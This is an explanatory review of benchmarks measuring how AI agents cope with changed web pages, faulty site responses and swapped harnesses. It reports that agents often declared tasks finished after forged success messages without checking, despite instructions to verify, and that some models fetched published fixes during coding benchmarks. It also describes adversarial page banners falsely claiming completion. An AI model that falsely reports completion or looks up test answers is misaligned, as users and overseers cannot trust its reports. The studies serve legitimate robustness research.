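Estimating b, c and d would still require running each agent. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) similarly relies on past runs. It describes SkillDelta, a system that predicts whether a skill will help on a new task from the same agent's past runs with and without skills. These predictions can keep an agent from using a harmful skill, but they require past runs on similar tasks, which a new agent does not have.

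## Web pages that look different

Some agents operate web pages as a person would, by clicking and typing, instead of calling tools or opening skills. Developers can change how a page looks without changing what it does. A calendar site may switch to a dark theme, translate its labels, or replace a pop-up calendar with a plain date field. Most people would still be able to book a meeting after these changes.

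What an agent notices depends on its input channel, the form in which the harness passes the page to the model. Some agents receive only a screenshot and answer with coordinates, such as a click 612 pixels across and 340 down. Others receive the page's HTML or its accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels. Browsers produce this tree for screen-reading software, and an agent that receives it can pick a button by its number. Many agents receive both a screenshot and the tree.

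### Eight versions of the same apps

Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six small web apps for *OpenApps*: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Settings files control each app's appearance and content, so researchers can generate thousands of versions without changing the task.

The main experiment compares eight versions, including the default. Three change the appearance, with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, or an ornate font. Four change the content, with long descriptions, misleading descriptions, German text, or adversarial text such as a banner stating that the task is complete. Each change applies to all six apps at once.

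The fifteen tasks are deliberately simple, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list. A program counts a run as successful only if the app's final state matches the target exactly. Ullrich and colleagues ran seven agents more than 10,000 times in total. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their success rates say little about current agents, but they can still show whether one change affects different agents alike. These are the average success rates of five of them over all fifteen tasks, in percent:

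| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | UI-TARS | Kimi-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 78 | 75 | 41 | 21 | 8 |
| Dark theme | 81 | 69 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Black and white | 82 | 77 | 42 | 29 | 5 |
| Ornate font | 84 | 76 | 43 | 23 | 3 |
| Long descriptions | 82 | 78 | 19 | 12 | 14 |
| Misleading descriptions | 79 | 75 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Adversarial text | 81 | 75 | 23 | 2 | 10 |
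| German | 79 | 82 | 42 | 2 | 2 |

UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, receives only screenshots. The other four receive screenshots and the accessibility tree.

The study's best-known figure is that Kimi-VL's success rate ranged from 63% to 4%, but this excludes every task that Kimi-VL failed in all eight versions. Over all fifteen tasks, the range is 29% to 2%. Excluding tasks that an agent never solves is defensible, since they cannot get worse. But it widens the gap from 27 points to 59, and a forecaster cannot know which tasks to exclude until the runs are over. It also gives each agent its own set of tasks, so two agents' filtered averages are not comparable. Both ranges run from the best version to the worst. Kimi-VL's largest drop from the default was 19 points.

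Results on single tasks vary even more. On forwarding a message, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 42% to 0%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, Ullrich and colleagues report a range of 75% to 20%, although their detailed results also include a version with 100%. These rates come from very few runs. GPT-4o's best result is consistent with three successes in seven attempts, and its average over the eight versions was about 12%. If its true success rate were 12% in every version and each were run seven times, chance alone would produce three or more successes in at least one version about a quarter of the time. The researchers also singled out this task because it varied most.

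Some of the differences in success rate are too large and regular to be chance. When the task was to remove a saved place from the map, UI-TARS succeeded in 93% of default runs and in every run with the ornate font, the black-and-white theme or German. It failed every run with the dark theme, long descriptions or adversarial text.

### Variation within and between versions

Most benchmarks test agents on one fixed copy of a site, and Ullrich and colleagues wanted to know how much variation such tests miss. For each task, they computed the standard deviation of success (1 or 0) over repeated runs in one version, and again over the runs from all versions together. If each version has the same number of runs, the two are related by

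total variance = average variance within versions + variance of the version averages.

If an agent always succeeds in four versions and always fails in the other four, the standard deviation of its results is 0 within each version but 0.5 across all eight. If an agent has a 50% chance of success in every version, both standard deviations are about 0.5, because the version makes no difference.

For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation across all runs was more than twice that within a fixed version. Testing on a fixed version can therefore hide variation, but this comparison exaggerates the effect when there are few runs. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time in every version, most sets of three runs contain only failures, and the standard deviation within a version averages about 0.16. Pooling 24 such runs from eight versions gives about 0.28. The agent would look almost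 twice as variable across versions, even though the version had no effect. Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL had success rates low enough for this to matter. The version averages in the table are stronger evidence, at least where the differences are large. GPT-4o's eight averages are within 6 points of each other, and the lowest is for the default version.

### The dark theme as a forecast

The dark theme lowered UI-TARS's success rate from 41% to 5%, which Ullrich and colleagues suggest may be due to lower contrast. Most other agents also did worse, and only GPT-4o improved, but the declines were much smaller. In log-odds, which allow for different starting success rates, UI-TARS fell by about 2.6, Kimi-VL by 0.7, Qwen2.5-VL by 0.5 and Claude by 0.3. A forecast based only on UI-TARS's result would therefore have been right about the direction of the effect on most other agents but would have greatly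 overestimated its size.

The pattern did not even hold for UI-TARS once the screen size changed:

| Screen size in pixels | Default | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% |

(The averages are higher than in the earlier table, so they evidently cover a different set of tasks or runs.) The theme has the same colours at every screen size, so low contrast alone cannot explain the collapse on the largest screen. To predict this failure, a forecaster would have needed to know the theme, the agent and the screen size, which is set in the harness, and to know that the three interact.

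With the dark theme, UI-TARS opened an app unrelated to the task in half of its runs, compared with 5% for the default, and it repeated the same actions almost twice as often. The logs don't show why the agent failed in these ways.

When a page's content changes, even whether the score rises or falls depends on the agent. Misleading descriptions lowered UI-TARS's score by 18 points and Kimi-VL's by 14, but raised Qwen2.5-VL's by 15. German text lowered Kimi-VL's score by 19 points and raised Claude's by 7. A label such as "page translated into German", though easy to assign in advance, is of little use to a forecaster if the change lowers one agent's score and raises another's.

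### Do the effects of two changes add up?

Real redesigns usually change several things at once. If the effects added up, researchers could measure each change once and predict any combination. Ullrich and colleagues tested some combinations on 12 tasks, with UI-TARS and two forms of GPT-4o, one of which received the accessibility tree as well as screenshots.

UI-TARS succeeded in 67% of runs in the default version, 75% in German and 0% with the dark theme. Adding the two effects predicts a success rate of 67 + 8 − 67, or 8%, with both changes, close to the measured 11%. This is a weak test, because the dark theme alone had already reduced the score to zero and it could not fall further. GPT-4o succeeded in every run of every version when it had the tree, and in at most 11% of runs in any version without it.

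The researchers point out that both UI-TARS and GPT-4o with screenshots only scored lower on pages that mix English and German than on pages in German alone. UI-TARS scored 67% compared with 75%, and GPT-4o scored 0% compared with 11%. A rate of 11% fits one success in nine runs, so the difference for GPT-4o may be a single run. UI-TARS scored the same on the mixed pages as on the English ones. A more informative test would combine two changes with moderate effects, such as the long and the misleading descriptions, which separately lowered UI-TARS's score by 22 and 18 points.

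### Difficulty ratings assigned in advance

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels assigned beforehand correlate with agents' failures. The benchmark covers 97 kinds of page control, such as sliders, date pickers and sortable tables, with 30 short tasks for each. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the task descriptions and Claude Code built the pages. A person then completed every task twice, taking 2.7 steps on average, while agents were allowed up to 20.

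Each description sets eight features of the scene, including theme, spacing, placement and clutter (how much else is on the page). GPT-5.2 Pro also rated each task's difficulty on seven scales before any agent attempted it, so the ratings are advance labels. Guan and colleagues then correlated them with failure rates:

| Rating | All channels | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
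| Precision required | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Difficulty of hitting the target | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Number of competing choices | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Behaviour of feedback | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Depth of menus and layers | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Visibility of the current state | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Similar items to tell apart | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

All seven ratings correlate with failure rate in the expected direction. In a straight-line fit, the precision rating alone explains about a fifth of the variation in failure rate between tasks (its correlation squared). The overall difficulty tier also predicted failure. Agents with screenshots alone solved 83.0% of tasks in the easiest tier and 49.5% in the hardest, while agents that also had the tree solved 87.7% and 71.4%.

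This is some of the better evidence that failure is predictable, because nobody fitted the ratings to the agents' results. The ratings predict failure better than human effort would, at least for some controls. People needed no more than two steps for nine of the 97 kinds of control on which agents averaged below 60%. Dragging a column to a new width took them 1.7 steps on average, but agents succeeded 24.4% of the time. The precision rating reflects part of this difference, perhaps because GPT-5.2 Pro had learned from published work that agents struggle with sliders and dragging. The rating would then be partly a relational feature, because it would draw on knowledge of agents as well as pages.

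But the ratings predict which tasks are hard, not how much harder the same task becomes after an update. Guan and colleagues compared cluttered tasks with other tasks, rather than running each task with and without clutter. GPT-5.2 Pro also had instructions to make tasks hard by adding things like clutter and tight spacing. Cluttered tasks may therefore be harder for other reasons too.

Comparing input channels partly controls for differences between tasks, because every channel used the same ones. When agents saw only screenshots, their success rate was 14.3 points lower on tasks with medium clutter than on uncluttered ones. When they also had the tree, it was just 0.2 points lower. If the cluttered tasks were harder in every respect, both groups should have done noticeably worse. Compact spacing was associated with a drop of 13.6 points with screenshots alone and 4.5 with the tree. The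 benchmark includes 310 tasks with a dark theme and 454 with an off-centre control, but the researchers highlight only clutter and spacing and report no comparable effect for theme or placement. The dark-theme result from OpenApps therefore remains unchecked on this larger set.

Guan and colleagues also ran eight combinations of model and channel twice on 278 tasks to measure how much results vary between runs. Success rates differed by at most 1.4 percentage points, but outcomes on individual tasks were much less stable. GPT-5 mini with screenshots solved 52.5% of the tasks in each run, yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time.

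### Old designs, swapped controls and distorted pages

Websites also change through complete redesigns. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TIMEWARP*, rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, most of them modelled on successive periods of the web. The 231 tasks and the underlying data stay the same, although the designs differ in their code and in how their search works as well as in looks. The most useful experiment for prediction trained a small model, Qwen-3 4B, on examples from the oldest design only, then tested it on all six:

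| Success rate (%) | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| After training on design 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Difference | +1.0 | +0.7 | −2.9 | −5.5 | −9.1 | −10.1 |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that failure often grows with distance from the training version. The trained model's scores seem to break this pattern on the sixth design, but the untrained model also did better on that design, and the loss from training is largest there. Distance is a relational feature that can be established before a run if the training data are known. Here, though, distance is only the order of the designs, and the sixth is a minimal layout rather than the next period in the series. Other models also followed the pattern less closely. After the same training, Llama-3.1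 8B scored almost as high on the fourth design (17.8%) as on the first (18.1%).

A redesign changes too many things at once to show which of them matters. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses six mock sites that can display the same task with a different version of a single control, such as a pop-up calendar or a plain date field. With the pop-up, an agent clicks a day. With the field, it has to turn "4 October 2026" into the format the field expects. The instructions and the test for success stay the same, and 82 of the 152 tasks are copies of another task with one control changed. The paper defines a sensitivity gap as the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on their variants, but its published results combine the two groups and give no gap for any agent. Each agent also ran only once. Many outcomes changed between identical runs in ComponentBench,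 so a gap based on a few pairs of tasks would be hard to trust without repeated runs.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, can vary the strength of a change. They built ten sites with 149 tasks and distorted the pages by resizing text, rotating elements and shifting their positions. A separate condition leaves the look alone and clutters the page code with split-up text and hidden decoys. Researchers can adjust both, which would let them test whether twice the distortion causes twice the damage, or whether agents cope up to some point and then fail abruptly. The reported experiments use a single moderate level, so that question remains open. At this level, all eight models passed fewer of the checkpoints within tasks, which makes the direction unusually consistent. The size was not. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 started almost level, at 55.5% and 55.0%, and the visual distortion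 cost them 6.4 and 13.4 points. (The benchmark's other conditions change how a site responds to actions.)

### What the agent can see

If a page changes only its colours, an agent that works from the accessibility tree alone will usually receive the same text as before. Its score can then differ only because of variation between runs. This is one of the few forecasts that needs no data about the agent's ability. A developer can check whether the text changed by comparing the trees from before and after the update. Similarly, decoys hidden in the code cannot affect an agent that sees only screenshots, unless they change what appears on the screen or what a click does.

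The guarantee does not cover the many agents that read page code but also see screenshots, because a visual change can affect them through the image. All the models that Bai and colleagues tested received both screenshots and HTML, yet the visual distortion lowered their scores by about 8 points on average, compared with 4 for the clutter in the code. The argument also applies only when the input is unchanged, in which case the score should be too. A changed input may still do no harm, as with the black-and-white theme in OpenApps.

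How much does access to the tree matter in practice? These are the overall success rates of six models in ComponentBench, where only the input channel and the matching way of pointing at things changed:

| Model | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 48.9% | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 50.5% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 63.3% | 14.4 |
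| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 85.4% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 77.1% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 83.8% | −2.3 |

Agents with the tree and agents without it differ by 13 points on average. The gap between the easiest and hardest tasks is larger, at 16 points for agents with the tree and 33 for agents without it. The input channel therefore predicts overall success less well than a good rating of task difficulty, and it predicts almost nothing for models that handle screenshots well.

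Environment structure is better at predicting whether a visual feature will matter. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case because its overall scores with screenshots and with the tree are so close. On uncluttered pages, it solved 86.1% of tasks from screenshots and 81.6% with the tree. On pages with medium clutter, the rates were 72.6% and 82.3%. A forecaster who knew only the model's average would expect the channel to make little difference, and knowing only that the page was cluttered would not tell them whether to expect a loss of 13 points or none. Knowing both the clutter level and the channel would have been enough here, although the comparison is between different tasks.

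Older models show a cruder version of the same effect. In OpenApps' combination tests, GPT-4o scored at most 11% with screenshots alone and 100% with the tree, while changing the theme or language moved its score by at most 11 points with either input. In WebPageBench, Qwen3.8-27B solved 74% to 76% of tasks with page code and 48% with screenshots, but the harness also differed.

Redesigns are a harder case because they change a page's code as well as its appearance. Ishmam and Marino found that the success rate of Qwen-3 VL 8B varied by about 8 points between designs when it read the HTML or the tree, and by 18.8 points when it used screenshots with numbered labels on the clickable elements. The success rate of Gemma-3 12B varied by about 7 points in all three cases. Both models varied less with plain screenshots, but Qwen-3 VL solved about 1% of tasks or fewer in every design, so its success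 rate had almost no room to fall. The rule that screenshot agents are more fragile thus held for one of the two models.

Access to page code can also be a handicap. In ComponentBench, agents in the Browser-Use harness, which lets them act directly on elements in the page code, had the highest success rates overall. But they solved only 29.7% of the tasks that involve dragging, compared with 57.4% for agents with screenshots alone. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the harness's actions, which cannot reproduce a real mouse drag. The problem was predictable from the list of actions the harness offers. If a site's developers replaced an "add to list" button with a drag-and-drop control, the harness's list of actions would better predict whether an agent would fail than any measure of how different the new page looks.

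## Web pages that respond differently

A page can keep its design and controls but respond differently when someone uses it. Suppose that after an update, a calendar site's server fails to store a new meeting, but the page displays "Saved". A developer who compares the page's accessibility tree before and after the update will find no difference, because the fault appears only after a click.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces BreakingWeb, a perturbation test that includes many faults of this kind. The test changes the site's content, server data, network responses or page behaviour while keeping the instruction and the success criterion fixed.

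### 519 pairs of runs

BreakingWeb runs working copies of seven sites: Gmail, Amazon, Reddit, the hotel site Booking, the share-trading site Robinhood, a course site and a patient portal. Each of its 519 tasks comes with one change to the site, written for that task. An agent attempts each task once on the unmodified site and once with the change, and remembers nothing between runs.

Some changes add content before the agent arrives, such as near-identical products in the shop. Others rearrange the server's data, for example by scrambling timestamps. Many intercept requests between the page and the server and return an error, old data or a false confirmation. A few alter how the page handles clicks and typing. About 40% of the changes combine two or three of these mechanisms.

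A program scores each run by comparing the server's data before and after it, so a "Saved" message does not count if the server stored nothing. The score is the weighted share of required changes the agent made, minus penalties for altering anything it should have left alone. If a user asks the agent to mark five invoice emails as read and it marks four, it scores 0.8 but does not pass. It also fails if it marks all five and one unrelated message.

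A competent user must also be able to notice each change and work around it with a limited number of extra actions. At least two people reviewed each change, but one published example may not meet this rule. In a Robinhood task, the site rejects the first two orders and returns "pending" for later ones. Yin and colleagues describe a server that never carries out an order, which leaves no obvious way to finish the task.

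### How far the scores fell

Six agents received the accessibility tree as text, and three received only screenshots. These are their pass rates:

| Agent | Unmodified site | Changed site | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 | 0.95 |
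| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 | 1.02 |
| Opus 4.7, screenshots | 33.7% | 15.8% | 17.9 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 10.2% | 5.6% | 4.6 | 0.65 |

The six text-reading agents lost 22.9 points on average. Each failed between 40% and 68% of the tasks it had solved on the unmodified site, about half on average. Fewer than 1% of their runs ended because they reached the 40-action limit.

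The values in the last column are surprisingly similar. Subtracting 1 from every agent's starting log-odds reproduces all nine scores on the changed sites to within about 4 points. The same subtraction gives 15% and 9% for two further models, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B, which scored 18.1% and 9.1%. The drops in log-odds varied much more when several agents faced a single change, such as the dark theme or the defective skills. Averaging over hundreds of different changes probably evens out the agents' particular weaknesses. A forecaster could therefore predict a new agent's overall loss on this collection fairly well from its score on the unmodified sites, but not which changes would cause the loss.

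### People on the same tasks

Four people attempted 140 of the tasks, with different people doing the unmodified and changed versions of each. On the first attempt, their pass rate was 76.4% on the unmodified versions and 66.4% on the changed ones, a drop of 10.0 points. Each person then repeated the task immediately after a reset, and the pass rates were 80.7% and 75.0%, a drop of 5.7 points.

Yin and colleagues find that the agents' drops are three to five times as large as people's drops on their second attempts. People's first attempts are the fairer comparison, because no agent retried a site after meeting its trap. Compared with people's first attempts, the agents lost roughly two to three times as many points. In log-odds, people lost about 0.5 on their first attempts, or half as much as most agents.

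The human figures are also noisy. With 140 tasks in each condition, the standard error of the drop is about 5 points, so the drop of 5.7 points could easily be chance. Individual people passed between 60% and 89% of unmodified tasks on their first attempt. When the researchers had someone else repeat 35 of the tasks, the two people's second attempts had the same outcome only 69% of the time. Even so, the changes fairly clearly hurt agents more than people, but it is less certain that a person could recover from every change.

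### A forged success message

In 84 of the tasks, the main change is a false success message. When the agent tries to add a product to its shopping cart, the server discards the request but returns the response that normally means success. The page may also display a green "Saved" banner. After discarding a set number of requests, the server behaves normally, so an agent that opens the cart, finds it empty and tries again can still finish the task.

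The six text-reading agents failed 70% of these runs, with failure rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item it had bought. It submitted the return, received the forged response and declared the task finished at its fifth step, without rereading the order's status. It had passed this task on the unmodified site. The agents had instructions to verify that the task was complete before reporting back.

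The 70% figure alone does not show that forged messages are unusually harmful, because the same agents failed 67% of all runs on changed sites, and some tasks were hard to begin with. The paired drops are more informative. In a smaller set of tasks, the drop was 51.5 points when the only change was a silently discarded request and 4.8 points when the only change was a set of lookalike items.

Discarded requests also fit the wider pattern of failures. In 75% of the text-reading agents' classified failures on modified sites, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. These labels were assigned post hoc by applying rules to the log of each failed run. Without the same count for failures on the unmodified sites, it is unclear how much of this behavior the modifications caused.

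Missing error signals also matter for agents that call tools. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded shopping workflows at 167 points and let agents continue from a correct value, a plausible but wrong value, or an explicit error. Across ten models, the wrong values roughly halved task success and did more harm than the explicit errors. Adding a checker made the agents notice and refetch suspicious values more often but improved final success only a little. Telling an agent to reread the page may therefore recover few additional tasks.

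### Seven labels for recovery

Yin and colleagues gave each change one of seven labels for the behaviour that recovery mainly requires. These are advance labels, written into each change's specification. *PrimBench*, the project's documentation under an earlier name, defines the same seven labels and pairs them with kinds of change, without giving any agent results. The average drops in pass rate, in points, are:

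| Label | What recovery requires | Six text-reading agents | Range | Three screenshot agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Leaving a blocked path for another | 33.3 | 25.6 to 37.8 | 16.7 |
| Verification | Checking that an action took effect | 32.6 | 25.4 to 39.4 | 25.4 |
| Grounding | Picking the right item among lookalikes | 25.6 | 14.3 to 34.5 | 11.3 |
| Planning | Ordering steps and revising the order | 15.7 | 3.8 to 28.8 | 6.4 |
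| State tracking | Knowing which steps are done | 14.3 | 8.3 to 19.0 | 11.1 |
| Patience | Waiting, or retrying at a sensible rate | 10.0 | 0.0 to 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Exploration | Finding another way to act | 7.2 | 2.7 to 13.5 | 4.5 |

Five of the six text-reading agents had their largest drop in mean score, which includes partial credit, on backtracking or verification. The sixth, Opus 4.7, lost most on planning. All three screenshot agents had their largest drop in pass rate on verification, even though they usually failed in a different way, by repeating an action that had no effect. This is good evidence that a label assigned from the environment can predict where quite different agents will lose most.

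Bai and colleagues found a similar regularity on their ten sites when they made some buttons respond only to a double click. When the page did not announce the new rule, each of the eight models had its lowest score of any condition, and the average share of checkpoints passed fell from about 54% to 26%. In another condition, 35% of actions failed to execute, but the average fell only to 46%. Repeating the same click eventually works in the second condition, but in the first the agent has to try something else, which resembles backtracking, although this label for their results is post hoc.

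A notice on the page announcing the double-click rule raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 10.1 points and GLM-4.6V's by 0.3. The kind of change predicted which condition was worst for every model, but not how much a notice would help.

### What the labels leave out

Yin and colleagues chose their labels to cover failures reported in earlier studies of agents. Like the difficulty ratings in ComponentBench, the labels therefore reflect knowledge about agents as well as websites, which is legitimate in a forecast about newer agents. Nobody predicted before the runs how large each label's effect would be, or that backtracking and verification would hurt performance the most.

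A label can also obscure the mechanism that causes the failure. The forged response in the item-return task is labelled "backtracking", although the agent failed because it did not verify. Discarded requests and lookalikes (51.5 and 4.8 points) differ more than any two labels do. Like the label, the mechanism is known in advance, and it may be the better predictor.

Changes with the same label can have very different effects on different sites. Those labelled backtracking lowered the mean score by 0.45 on Amazon, Reddit and Robinhood, by 0.12 on Booking, and not at all on Gmail, which has 16 of them. The Gmail result contradicts Yin and colleagues' statement that the weakness appears on every site with such changes. Changes labelled verification had a more consistent effect, lowering the mean score on all seven sites by between 0.12 and 0.47.

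Starting scores only roughly predict how many points an agent loses. Gemini 3.1 Pro started highest and lost the most, but Gemini 3 Flash started slightly above GPT-5.4 and lost 5.6 fewer points. Opus 4.7 started fourth among the text-reading agents and had the largest planning loss in mean score.

Low starting scores also hide part of the harm on exploration. The text-reading agents passed only about 38% of the unmodified exploration tasks, and after the change they failed about a third of those they had passed. That is much more than the 7.2-point drop suggests, but less than the rate of about half for all labels together.

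### Repeats, stronger changes and combinations

Chance can move an average drop by a few points but cannot account for a 23-point drop. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 attempted a set of 140 task pairs three times, and their average drops were 27.1 ± 1.4 and 27.6 ± 2.5 points. The researchers also ran two agents on 56 tasks with three random seeds, which produce different products, messages and other starting data. The drop was positive in all six combinations of agent and seed, and clearly above zero in five.

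Results for single tasks are less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 374 tasks on the unmodified sites and failed about 156 of those after the changes, but it also solved about 13 that it had failed before. If the changes rarely help, those 13 successes are mostly due to chance, and chance probably turned at least as many successes into failures. GPT-5.4 mini lost about 117 tasks and gained about 24. The claim that agents fail half of the tasks they had solved therefore somewhat overstates the harm. Running the agents twice on the unmodified sites would show by how much, as researchers have done for coding agents.

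Stronger changes did more harm when their strength was measured appropriately. For forged success messages, the researchers varied the number of discarded requests from zero to three, and the pass rates of all three agents they tested fell with each additional discarded request. This is expected if an agent has to catch each false success separately. An agent with a 50% chance of noticing each one would recover from one discarded request half the time, from two a quarter of the time, and from three an eighth of the time.

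Adding more lookalike items did not produce a steady decline. Yin and colleagues suggest that each extra item also changes the layout and the order of the list, so a fourth lookalike can push the correct product to a more visible place. Before using the strength of a change as a predictor, a forecaster would have to check that increasing the strength changes only the difficulty.

The combined effect of the two changes was close to the sum of their separate effects. In the smaller set of tasks, lookalikes alone lowered scores by 4.8 points and discarded requests alone lowered them by 51.5, for a sum of 56.3. Scores fell by 57.1 points on tasks with both. Because each condition used different tasks, the researchers also tested all four combinations on the same 60 tasks with three agents. They estimated an interaction of 6.1 points (95% interval −2.2 to 14.4), which is compatible with either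 simple addition or a moderate departure from it. This second comparison is a better test of addition than the one in OpenApps, where one score had already reached zero.

### Forecasting an agent that was left out

The averages published by Yin and colleagues allow a rough held-out forecast, which they did not make themselves. Each of the six text-reading agents' drops can be predicted by averaging the other five agents' drops for each of the seven labels. These predictions miss by about 6 points on average, compared with about 10 when the same overall drop is predicted for every label. The labels therefore help predict the drops of an agent left out of the averages.

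Part of the remaining error is probably chance. Each agent's drop on backtracking or verification is measured on 70 to 80 tasks and has a standard error of about 6 points. Patience has only about 25 tasks, so the standard error is larger, and the prediction for Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 17 points there.

This forecast is fairly easy, because the left-out agent meets the same changes on the same sites. Yin and colleagues checked whether the ranking of labels depends on particular sites or mechanisms. Rankings computed with one site left out had rank correlations of 0.86 to 1.00. When they drew half of the kinds of change at random, backtracking and verification were both among the top three labels in 81% of 200 draws, compared with about 14% if the ranks were random. The ranking is therefore stable, but these checks do not predict the size of a drop on a site or under a mechanism not included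 in the calculation.

The released data would support that harder test. They contain one row for each run, with the agent, task, site, condition and score, and the files describing each change give its label and mechanism. Someone could fit

log-odds of passing = θ − β − γ,

where θ and β are again the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, and γ is the extra difficulty that goes with the label (zero on the unmodified site). The fit would leave out one agent, one site and every forged success message. The left-out agent's runs on unmodified sites would supply its θ and help to estimate β for the left-out tasks, and the formula would then predict its results on the changed versions. A second fit would use a single γ for all changes. If the labels did not beat it, they would be describing this particular collection more than predicting failure. The mechanism could compete in the same way,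 except for a mechanism that was left out, where only the label can offer a forecast.

Even a successful forecast might soon be out of date, because the six text-reading agents use models from late 2025 and early 2026. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected faults into a workflow on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. In later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case observed, before receiving any advice on recovery. The experiments used a single workflow, and the prompt supplied the exact text to enter. But if newer models routinely check what the server has stored, the 2026 estimate of how much difficulty verification adds would soon be too high, and a forecaster would have to run current agents to correct it.

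## The same model in a different harness

A redesigned web page affects an agent only through what the harness passes to the model. Coding agents allow a more direct test of the harness because researchers can replace it while keeping the model and the task the same.

Suppose a model has to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. In a harness with only a command-line tool, it runs one command to search the files for the date function, another to print part of the right file, and a third to overwrite the faulty lines. In a harness with structured tools, it gives a search tool a pattern, a reading tool a file name and a range of lines, and an editing tool the old text and its replacement. The same fixes are possible in both, but the model has to express each step differently.

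The rest of the harness usually changes too. The command-line harness mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while Claude Code sends about 16,600. If the history grows too long for the model, Claude Code condenses it, whereas mini-SWE-agent stops.

One would expect changing the harness to cause many failures. On the edited tool servers, just adding a tool or rewording a description lowered scores, and a new harness replaces all the tools and descriptions at once. In published comparisons, Yao and colleagues found a spread of 23.8 points between six harnesses, and Zheng and colleagues found a spread of 27.4 points between five harnesses running one model.

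### A swap compared with a rerun

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that neither comparison shows how much scores vary when the same model is rerun in the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, another harness with structured tools, and reran every model in at least one of them. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests. They split these into the 45 hardest, which annotators expected to take a programmer more than an hour, and 445 others that they could score. They blocked internet access after finding that 71% of earlier runs by the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix.

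Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other:

| What differs between the two runs | 45 hardest tasks (median) | 445 other tasks (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 6–8% |
| The harness | 13% | 7–8% |
| The model | 26% | – |

Swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same agent, while swapping the model changed twice as many on the hardest tasks.

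A short calculation shows what equal flip rates can rule out. Suppose a task has a chance p of success in one harness and q in the other. Two runs in the first harness disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and one run in each harness disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two rerun rates from the swap rate leaves

(p − q)².

If a new harness turned 10% of tasks from certain successes into certain failures, the flip rate would rise by 10 points. If it lowered every task's chance of success by 10 points, the average score would also fall by 10 points, but the flip rate would rise by only 1 point. So the table is good evidence that changing the harness doesn't reliably break a large set of tasks, but weak evidence against a small loss spread over all of them.

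Average scores are better for detecting a small, widespread loss. Over four models on the larger task set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. In eight of the twelve comparisons of two harnesses on a single model, the scores were within 5 points of each other. Liu and Han also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks. It stayed within one task of its usual score when they removed the editing tools, removed the command line, or installed a release from a year earlier.

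They also checked whether each harness reliably wins certain tasks. For two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which a pair of harnesses disagreed on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in 5 cases, and the winner changed in 7. This is close to the even split expected by chance, though 12 cases is a small sample.

### What a missing rerun can do to a study

In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. A researcher who had done only the second run would have reported a harness effect and could easily have found a plausible cause for it in the logs.

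The same risk affects any before-and-after study, whether the change is to a tool, a library or a web page. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran each unchanged setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A drop of a few points is therefore hard to interpret when it comes from one run before the change and one run after. This applies to several of the smaller effects of rewording tool descriptions and to many of the changes on single tasks in MCPEvol-Bench.

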